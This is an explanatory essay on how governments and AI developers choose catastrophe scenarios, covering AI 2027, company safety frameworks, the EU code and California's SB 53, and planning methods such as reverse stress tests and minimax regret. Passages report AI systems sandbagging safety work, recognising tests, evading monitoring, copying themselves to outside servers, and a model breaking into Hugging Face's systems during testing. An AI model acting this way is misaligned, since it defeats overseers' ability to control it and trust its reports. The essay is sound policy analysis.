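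By late 2026 AI had proved famous conjectures, which is hard to reconcile with the view that capability grows slowly. But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about adoption, and on adoption the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* contains evidence for both sides. Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers still ranged from 1.04 to 4 times, which suggests bottlenecks even in the occupation where AI has advanced furthest. But Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, and few normal technologies have spread that fast.

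### Readers and plans

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, according to the group, and team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, recommended the story on the site. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #51* summarized it, and the forecasting platform Metaculus opened a series of questions on its milestones. The podcasters Rodriguez and Cox write that millions have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance.

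Vance's reaction is the best-documented case of a senior official responding to the scenario. In a *New York Times* interview in May 2025, he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. In the story, the same worry makes OpenBrain's leaders reluctant to stop using Agent-4. Vance had read the story and still saw the race as the main obstacle to stopping, but he may have held this view long before he read it, so the interview doesn't show that the story encouraged a race.

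There is much less evidence that the scenario changed plans. None of these accounts identifies a law, budget or company policy that changed because of it. The British government's 2026 Take-Off scenario has a similar plot. The officials who wrote it may have borrowed from AI 2027, but they had other sources, and the government had already discussed an existential threat from AI in 2023.

AI 2027's most visible effect is on the questions people ask. Journalists asked whether the date had slipped, Metaculus users forecast the milestones, and critics challenged the timelines model in detail. Fewer people publicly debated what a government should do if OpenBrain's safety team brought it inconclusive evidence about Agent-4, a question that would matter whether this happened in 2027 or 2035.

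### The range in November 2026

Expert forecasts still differed by a decade or more. On 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median for full automation. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was around the first half of 2028, and Narayanan and Kapoor had written of decades. Some of the gap exists because these forecasts are for different milestones, but whether all work is automated within a few years or by 2040 still matters to anyone planning schools or pensions.

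Erdil, a sceptic whose median is 2040, also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. That outcome would be close to the AI Futures Project's scenario, about a year later. If one such explosion in ten led to a catastrophe (an invented figure that many would consider low), the chance of catastrophe by that route would be 2%, five times the 0.4% that justified the water authority's dam repairs. Erdil and Kokotajlo could disagree about the central case for years and still support many of the same precautions.

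### One story or several

Writing a single scenario leaves room to work out details. A team writing five would probably not have asked who sits on the committee, or what researchers could learn by adding noise to Agent-4. People will also read one good story to the end and argue about it. A story with dates can publicly turn out wrong, as the chapter on China did, while a set of scenarios covering every pace of progress can hardly be wrong.

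Readers can reject a scenario this detailed all at once. If 2028 begins without superintelligence, many people will conclude that AI 2027 was wrong about the danger as well as the date, although both forecasters' medians were already later than 2027 when it came out. The second ending broadens the scenario less than it seems to, because both endings start from a fast takeoff, one dominant company, a close race with China and a system with the wrong goals. A reader who compares them has already accepted all four assumptions. A government that planned for both endings would still have no plan for a world in which AI improves slowly and criminals download it, or one in which three companies are equally advanced and their systems are trying to outwit one another.

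The AI 2027 team seems to have recognized this. It promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, and by the summer of 2026 it had written two more of its own, one about close rivals and one about a deal. Planners could now use the three scenarios as a set. The team could also easily help readers by printing its probability for each year beside the title, where journalists would see it.

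## Which AI catastrophes developers must prepare for

Readers of *AI 2027* need not decide whether to believe its story, but companies that build advanced AI must choose which dangers to test for before each release. Since 2023 the leading companies have published these choices in safety frameworks. Each framework names a few catastrophes, defines how capable a model must be before it could help cause them, and sets out the safeguards the company would then add. The research centre GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes the frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

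### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, dated 15 April 2025, covers only "severe harm". By this OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. A danger becomes a *tracked category* if it meets all five of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
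| Plausible | Someone can describe a chain of causes from an AI capability to severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for the harm |
| Severe | At least one plausible version is as large as the definition demands |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it |

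The plausibility condition is fairly easy to meet because OpenAI sets no minimum probability, whereas British officials leave a danger off their register if it is too unlikely. The measurability condition is much harder to meet. A danger can fail it if nobody has worked out how to test for it, however large or likely the danger is.

Three categories met the conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tests its major models against two thresholds in each. If a model reaches the *High* threshold, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the *Critical* threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Such a model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt development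 until it has specified them.

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion, nuclear weapons and "model autonomy". In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion and split autonomy into three parts. It kept AI self-improvement on the tracked list and moved self-replication and acting for long periods without direction to a new list of *research categories*, along with nuclear and radiological weapons. A nuclear weapon could cause severe harm, but OpenAI says it cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting.

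OpenAI promises to work on better threat models and tests for its research categories, but these categories have no thresholds of their own that would hold up a release. They include *sandbagging*, in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use, and the undermining of safeguards through deception or sabotage. Agent-4, the system in *AI 2027* that seems to do safety work badly on purpose, would fall mainly under these two categories.

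OpenAI does plan some protection against such a system. For example, if a model reaches High in a tracked category, its safeguards should withstand any ability testers have found in it to undermine them. But in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable risks. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the newsletter AI Lab Watch notes that cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. On that reading, a model with hidden goals but mediocre hacking skills could avoid triggering them.

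Outside experts and the US government can advise OpenAI on what belongs on the list, but the company decides. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the research categories and recommends changes. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI says the team remains.

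### How persuasion left one list and joined another

OpenAI's testing changed almost as soon as it removed persuasion from its tracked categories. In 2024 the company had rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for persuasion. It released its next major model, o3, the day after publishing the new framework and assessed it under the three remaining categories. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems it raised needed solutions across society. The company would instead rely on banning political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) found experts split over the decision.

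Other lists soon included manipulation. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that listed "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that developers must always assess. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in Europe and California. It covers four dangers, including manipulation.

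OpenAI covers manipulation in much less detail than the other three dangers. It has defined three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but none for manipulation, and it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. This is reasonable because the effect of an influence campaign depends on who runs it and how many people it reaches, which a test of the model alone cannot show. OpenAI put manipulation back on one of its lists because of the European code, but the code could not provide a good test for it.

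### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind choose

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no equivalent of the five conditions. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page. It describes four kinds of AI system that call for stronger precautions:

- systems that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons
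- systems that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets and some capacity for sabotage
- systems that automate research in fields where rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries

Anthropic defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", but doesn't specify a number of deaths. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining, among other things, how it chose the threats it assessed. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission.

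Anthropic treats a misaligned AI system as a main threat. No single test can reveal one, so the company asks for an argument rather than a test score. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* builds that argument from a series of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong, for example if its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

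An argument can cover a danger that a test would miss, but it is easier to get wrong, and Anthropic judges its own arguments. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. The research group METR found in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

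Ease of measurement still influences what Anthropic evaluates. Its category of automated research could include energy, robotics and weapons, but for now it evaluates only AI research, partly because that is "more tractable to assess". Even for AI research, Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. One version of the threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. If a normal year's progress multiplies a model's effective scale by 9, a year at double the pace would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

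A test can also stop being useful after a company adopts it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete tests no longer captured gains in capability, which made it less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model. A danger that was measurable in 2025 may not be in 2027, and a framework that tracks only measurable dangers would then have grounds to drop it just as models became more capable.

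Anthropic's four thresholds do not include cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds the omission odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic does list offensive cyber operations in rules it has proposed for governments, alongside biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

Anthropic no longer guarantees a safeguard against every danger on its list. The company used to promise that it would pause if it could not make its own models acceptably safe. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it will not commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. That may be true, but Anthropic can now judge a danger serious enough to recommend a precaution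 without promising to take that precaution itself.

Google DeepMind defines *critical capability levels* as the points at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds protections. It says it identifies risks systematically and reserves its strictest measures for the most severe ones. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. Like Anthropic, it combines test scores with a wider assessment of the model and an explicit decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

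### The European code

Under the European Union's AI Act, a *systemic risk* is one that the most capable general-purpose models create and that could have large effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act sets no minimum number of deaths. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, and those that don't sign it must show compliance in some other way.

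A company that signs must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks from its model. For each risk it identifies, it must write *risk scenarios* that describe how the harm could happen. In a loss-of-control scenario, for example, a model working on a coding task might steal a password and then copy itself to an outside server. The company could then test whether the model can do each step.

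This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring scenario planning. Unlike the British government's exercise, it has companies write scenarios for dangers already on their list, so a scenario can show how a danger might arise but is less likely to reveal a new one. Each company also decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

The code calls for measurable tiers for each of the four specified risks, which is difficult for loss of control. In Tier 3 of OpenAI's version, the model is so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". A model with that ability might hide it during testing. OpenAI describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

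### California's definition

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

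California's definition covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's framework does. If a model attacked a chemical plant by itself and killed 60 people, the event would meet California's definition but fall far short of the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's. Sixty deaths in 60 unrelated incidents would not meet California's definition.

"Foreseeable" works much as "plausible" does in scenario planning, and the law does not define it by a probability. A developer that has published a threshold for cyberattacks by its own model could hardly argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. This gives companies some reason to keep their published lists of risks short, although a short list could look bad after a disaster.

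California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and they must report serious incidents. The law does not set a capability level at which a company must stop, so each company chooses its own thresholds. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

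Anthropic and OpenAI were both still arguing for further rules in November 2026. Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards.

### A slow loss of control

Suppose that over ten years banks, hospitals, armies and ministries hand more and more decisions to AI systems. Each system mostly does what its owner wants, and each step saves money. By the end, nobody knows how to run these institutions without the systems, and people can no longer change course. This could be as serious as many of the dangers on the lists, but it would not happen on a particular date, and perhaps nobody would be to blame.

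| Rules | Who can add a danger | What it takes to add one | What happens to a slow loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Company leaders, with internal advice | All five conditions | Probably fails on measurability, so research at most |
| Anthropic's policy | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and a designated officer | A judgement about the most severe harms | Fits the definition of catastrophe but none of the four thresholds, unless systems commit sabotage |
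| EU code | The company for its own models, or the EU by revising the code | An analysis of what the model could do | The company would have to identify it as an extra risk |
| SB 53 | California's legislature | An amendment to the law | Excluded, because there is no single incident |

Even the EU code's definition of loss of control would probably not cover the hospital example. The definition covers people being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model. In the example, an engineer could shut down any of the systems, but the hospital would then stop working.

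A developer's tests may be the wrong way to measure this danger. Finding out how dependent a hospital has become on its AI requires switching the AI off for a day and seeing what the staff can still do. The hospital or its regulator could do that, but OpenAI could not. Developers can therefore reasonably leave this danger off their lists as long as it is on someone else's, but none of these four sets of rules puts it on anyone else's list.

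### The case for a short list

OpenAI says it set its definition of severe harm high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic similarly wants to keep its policy focused on the threats it ranks highest and to deal with other legal duties in separate documents. Testing takes skilled people, so a company that tested for forty dangers might do all of it badly.

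Anthropic's own work gives some evidence that a longer list of dangers would have made its testing less thorough. Its first policy, in 2023, covered only a handful of dangers and called for a full round of tests every three months. The company found that this schedule pushed its teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of more thorough ones and better methods, so in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months.

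Vaguely defined dangers are also a poor basis for rules. If a company promised to stop when its models became "too influential", its managers could always decide that this hadn't happened. A measurable threshold lets employees and outsiders see when a company has broken its promise.

These are good arguments for limiting the number of formal tests, but weaker ones for deciding which dangers deserve any precaution. The water authority did not need a reliable test for a failing dam to see that repairs were worth their cost at a probability of 0.4%. Likewise, a company can restrict what its models can reach on the internet, or log what they do, without first measuring how likely they are to misbehave.

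The two companies have also changed their minds about which dangers are vague. Anthropic's first policy tied stronger safeguards to a model's ability to replicate itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned that threshold into a checkpoint that only prompted more testing, because it no longer thought the abilities it had described were dangerous enough. Six months later OpenAI moved self-replication to its research list because the threat models were immature. Both decisions were defensible at the time, but neither company committed to a date for revisiting its decision.

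### What a tracked danger gets

Cyberattacks stayed on OpenAI's list. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold. A danger must be measurable to get onto the list, but once it is there, doubt about whether a model has reached a threshold can be enough to trigger safeguards.

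OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and required new monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. Part of this response was to a different event, in which another unreleased OpenAI model, during testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

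The list included the danger behind that breach but did not prevent it. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had warned, under cybersecurity, of models that could get around its monitoring and its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it runs them. But it was not monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Developers still have to judge which models might pose a listed danger, and they can get that wrong in the same way that they can misjudge which dangers to list.

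OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level. It was still using the April 2025 framework on 1 September, when it designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. By then it had written stricter safeguards and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met those safeguards, so it had followed the rule's purpose. But it worked out much of what "Critical" required only after it had a model that might qualify.

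The new monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as one called Sol. It checks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Because it doesn't depend on the list of dangers in the way the old tests did, it could detect some of the behaviour that OpenAI had left in its research categories, though it would not detect hospital staff losing the ability to work without AI.

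## Methods for choosing scenarios that keep catastrophes in view

AI developers start with a list of dangers and test their models for each one. Planners can also start with an existing plan and look for futures in which it fails. A hospital that did this might find that its emergency plan fails if its staff can no longer work without AI, a danger that none of the developers' rules cover. Most of the methods below start from a plan in this way, and planners can use them without first agreeing on which future is most likely.

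### Where a plan breaks

Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out *robust decision-making* in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (RAND, 2003). The approach is meant for *deep uncertainty*, when analysts don't know how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them, or when decision-makers can't agree on these points.

Analysts begin by listing the actions available, the uncertainties nobody controls and the measures of success. They build a computer model that links the three, then use it to test a plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. In *scenario discovery*, they search the results for the few conditions that separate the futures in which the plan fails from those in which it works. Those conditions become the scenario. Analysts choose it because the plan fails in it, whereas the British experts voted for the AI futures they found most diverse and interesting.

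In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in California planned to meet growing demand with more groundwater and recycled water, without accounting for climate change. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND later tested the plan against 200 futures. In 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate, which counted as failure.

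Three of the six uncertainties in the model explained the failures, but only in combination. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the share of rain soaking into the aquifers had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to cut imported water more than expected. This finding let the managers discuss one specific danger instead of arguing about climate change in general. RAND also tested a version of the plan in which the agency compared supply with demand every five years and took corrective action if the gap grew too large. This reduced the failures from 120 to about 30 with the same initial construction. The agency chose a version with some extra recycling and storage, which had 25 failures.

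The 120 failures in 200 runs show where the plan is weak. They don't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing, because nobody had estimated how likely each future was.

The same method can expose a central assumption that nobody has examined. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertainties and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much Congress would pay the uninsured. The guarantee saved money at almost any payment above zero. Lempert and colleagues helped to develop the method, so their account of its influence on Congress deserves some caution, but readers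 can check the point about the assumption.

The main burden is building the model, and the main weakness is that a model can't produce a future its builders never thought of. Lempert, Popper and Bankes tried to reduce this problem in their test case, a strategy for sustainable development. They asked colleagues to invent surprises that broke with current trends, added these to the model and ran the strategy again. Finally, they described the futures in which the strategy would still fail and which decision-makers might choose not to guard against.

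Nobody has a model that can calculate whether an AI policy would prevent a catastrophe. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests building software to generate thousands of AI scenarios, starting with the parts of the problem that interest many research groups. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) used human judgement instead in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. For each of four kinds of crisis (loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI and cyber attacks using AI), they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intends the harm. They then looked for a published scenario to fit each combination of features and kept the most severe if several fitted.

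This gave them 28 scenarios, which they compared with actions a government might need to take, such as cutting off a system's computing power. For each action, they asked whether the crisis would require it, whether a government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. Then they ranked the results by several rules, including one that counted only the worst cases.

Most of the rules gave similar rankings, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. When the team counted only actions that would change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a system already in use qualified in 32%. A government that followed the usual ranking could therefore become very good at convening emergency meetings without having any way to shut a system down.

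The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and doesn't put much weight on the ranking. The method's results also depend on how balanced its scenarios are. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the list.

### Starting from ruin

In a *reverse stress test*, planners assume their own organisation has failed and work back to what could have caused it. Britain's financial regulator began requiring banks to do this after the 2007–08 financial crisis. A bank that might use an ordinary stress test to check whether it would survive a 30% fall in house prices would use a reverse test to work out how far prices would have to fall to ruin it, and what else could do the same damage.

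Suppose a hospital can work from paper records for two days after its AI systems go down, but must turn ambulances away on the third. Its planners then ask what could keep the systems down for three days. The cause could be a cyberattack, a supplier withdrawing a model after catching it in sabotage, or a foreign government cutting off access. On 12 June 2026 the United States suspended access by foreign nationals to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A British hospital that relied on either model would have had to manage without it.

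The managers may disagree about which of the three causes is most likely, but staff can prepare for all of them by practising work without AI for longer than two days. This is the main advantage of starting from ruin and working backwards. The "what if?" analysis used by intelligence agencies also works backwards, but from one event that somebody has already thought of.

A few people who know the organisation well can apply the method in a day. It does not estimate how likely ruin is, and people tend to stop at the first familiar cause. They may also find their own failure hard to believe, so an outsider should lead the exercise.

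### Telling the story of a policy

*Scenario scrutiny* tests a proposal instead of an organisation. The proposal's advocate has to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of making AI companies legally liable for harm. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI company OpenBrain suspects that its best system has the wrong goals, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit would solve neither problem. It might work well against a company that carelessly sells a hacking tool, because the company and the courts would still exist after the harm. Writing the story therefore requires the advocate to specify which danger the law is meant to address.

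The group also found a gap in its own plans this way. While writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, it realised that neither country would have the technology to check that the other had stopped. The group added a crash programme to develop that technology, which changed what it recommends governments do first.

The group acknowledges that a story doesn't show which details its author is sure of, and that writing one can make people too confident in it. It therefore treats a good story as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. For a modest measure, the group suggests asking how far the author had to depart from their usual forecast before the measure made any difference. Advocates will write the story that suits them, so an opponent of the policy should write a second one in which the policy makes things worse.

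*Nearcasting* makes such stories easier to check. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed answering strategic questions about very powerful AI as if it were about to arrive in a world much like today's. Planners build the scenario from existing companies, laws and training methods, so people who work with them can point out mistakes. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers today, which agency would take charge, and what law would allow anyone to shut it down.

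Nearcasting means imagining that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. A planner can do this in an afternoon without forecasting when it will arrive. But the method reveals little about dangers that develop only after the world has changed, such as ten years of growing dependence on AI. Its scenarios also go out of date quickly. Karnofsky proposed nearcasting before the release of ChatGPT, so a scenario written then would describe an AI industry very different from today's.

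### When experts disagree twentyfold

These methods identify futures that deserve attention, but somebody still has to decide whether to pay for protection. The water authority's Plan B costs £10m, would halve the £5,000m loss from a dam failure, and is worth its cost if the chance of failure is above 0.4%. Suppose one engineer puts the chance at 0.1% and another at 2%, and neither can persuade the other.

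The authority can compare the *regret* of each choice, which is how much worse off that choice leaves it than the best choice would have. At a probability of 0.1%, Plan B saves an expected £2.5m, a net loss of £7.5m after costs. At 2%, it saves an expected £50m, a net gain of £40m.

| Choice | If the chance is 0.1% | If the chance is 2% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt Plan B | loses £7.5m | gains £40m | £7.5m |
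| Reject Plan B | £0 | £0 | £40m |

The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is Plan B, by a wide margin.

The authority should reject the plan if the two estimates add up to less than 0.8%. For example, if the lower estimate stays at 0.1%, it should reject the plan once the higher one falls below 0.7%, because rejecting it then costs at most £7.5m. With the original estimates, it should reject the plan if the plan costs more than £26.25m.

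For a choice like this, minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming the midpoint of the range, here 1.05%, so the result is sensitive to the highest estimate. A third engineer's estimate of 10% would raise the midpoint to about 5%, while a fourth's claim that the dam can't fail would lower it only slightly, because no estimate can go below zero. The authority should therefore ask how each engineer arrived at a figure before letting it set the range.

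### A portfolio

A portfolio divides money and staff among several futures. The water authority could also buy a £1m warning system that would halve the same £5bn loss. The expected gain after costs is £1.5m if the chance of that loss is 0.1%, and £49m if it is 2%, so both engineers should support the purchase.

With the warning system in place, a dam failure would cost £2,500m. If Plan B halves that loss, it saves £1,250m, so its £10m cost is justified once the probability of failure reaches 0.8%. Adding Plan B now has a largest regret of £8.75m, against £15m for leaving it out, so the rule still favours adding it, but much less strongly. If a survey of the dam brought the higher probability estimate down to 1.4%, the rule would favour leaving Plan B out. A survey is probably worth paying for before the authority spends the £10m.

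Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, divide AI policies in a similar way. Some are useful whether very capable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems and track how quickly they improve. Others are bets on timing. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense if AI advances quickly, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it advances slowly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues want governments to state which assumption each bet depends on, so officials know when to reconsider it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, would concentrate on the first group. They want the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race to advanced AI or slowing it down, and to keep its options open.

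Portfolios work badly when partial preparation gives no protection. Mengesha and colleagues found that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, with no substitute for any of them. In those scenarios, a government that funded only six might be no safer than if it had funded none.

### Terrible stories and tiny probabilities

The most serious objection to these methods is that anyone can justify any precaution by imagining a terrible enough scenario. Sarma and colleagues raise this against the argument that being unprepared for advanced AI is worse than preparing too early. They write that the argument, taken to extremes, can justify "almost any level of precautionary spending".

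Suppose the water authority ignored probabilities and chose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. If the dam holds, Plan B wastes £10m. If the dam fails, rejecting the plan costs £2,490m. The authority would therefore choose Plan B however unlikely a failure was, even if the plan cost £1,200m. A rule that gives the same answer for a one-in-a-billion event is useless for setting a budget, so planners need at least a rough range of probabilities.

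Planners should also count the harm that a precaution could do. Opponents of restrictions on powerful AI can describe catastrophes too, such as a pandemic that spreads because only two companies had the tools to design a vaccine. Comparing the scenarios doesn't settle the argument, but it keeps planners from accepting the first frightening one by default.

A range of probabilities is useful only if people can estimate small ones, and the evidence on AI is discouraging. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, some of them specialists and others *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The specialists were more worried about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, with rewards for good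 arguments, neither group had much changed the other's views.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another attempt by the same institute, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

Planners can't yet settle this by asking whether superforecasters or specialists forecast better. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that accuracy on those 38 questions had almost no relation to people's views on long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Specialists had given an 8.6% chance,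 and superforecasters a 2.3% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did.

The way a question is asked can matter more than who answers it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked the question. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some very rare events. Experts who have thought about the subject for years are probably less affected by this, but planners still shouldn't base a budget on one survey question.

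Planners can still use estimates this poor to find measures that both sides should support. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration have reason to disagree only about measures that become worthwhile at a probability between 0.12% and 20%, which tend to be expensive. Using a group's median forecast also helps, since in the tournament it was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's.

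The third objection is that an AI scenario that came to look absurd could damage trust. Politicians used the retirement of RCP8.5 to attack climate science in general. Nobody seems to have measured how much RCP8.5 reduced trust in climate researchers, and some of its loudest critics would have found another target. But people had presented RCP8.5 as business as usual, which made it easy to call a failed prediction. A flood engineer who tests a barrier against an extreme storm doesn't lose credibility when the storm fails to arrive. Leaving out a catastrophe that then happens also damages trust, as British officials found with Covid-19.

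### A selection procedure for AI risk

Sarma and colleagues suggest preparing for AI the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan. Without first agreeing on how likely the war is, those planners prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially those for which nobody is ready. The following steps turn that advice into a procedure for a government or a large company. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole, and some steps have more support than others.

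1. State what each scenario is for. A scenario might set the size of a stockpile, test whether a plan survives, or help researchers detect an effect, and the same one rarely does all three well. The purpose belongs beside the title, where people who read nothing else will see it. The history of RCP8.5 supports this step, since its developers meant it as a high case and other people used it as a baseline. No experiment has tested whether a label would have prevented that.

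2. Lower the plausibility threshold as severity rises. A £10m measure that halves the loss is worth its cost at 4% for a £500m disaster, at 0.4% for a £5bn one and at 0.04% for a £50bn one. A fixed threshold ignores this. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's risk assessment leaves out dangers with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year, and emerging risks more than two years away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, even if AI progressed slowly. That is roughly 0.02% a year, about 20 times the British minimum, so the short horizon is the greater obstacle. The support for this step is arithmetic. Planners should also ask for a "surprising" case, given how much that word widened people's ranges in Derbyshire's experiment.

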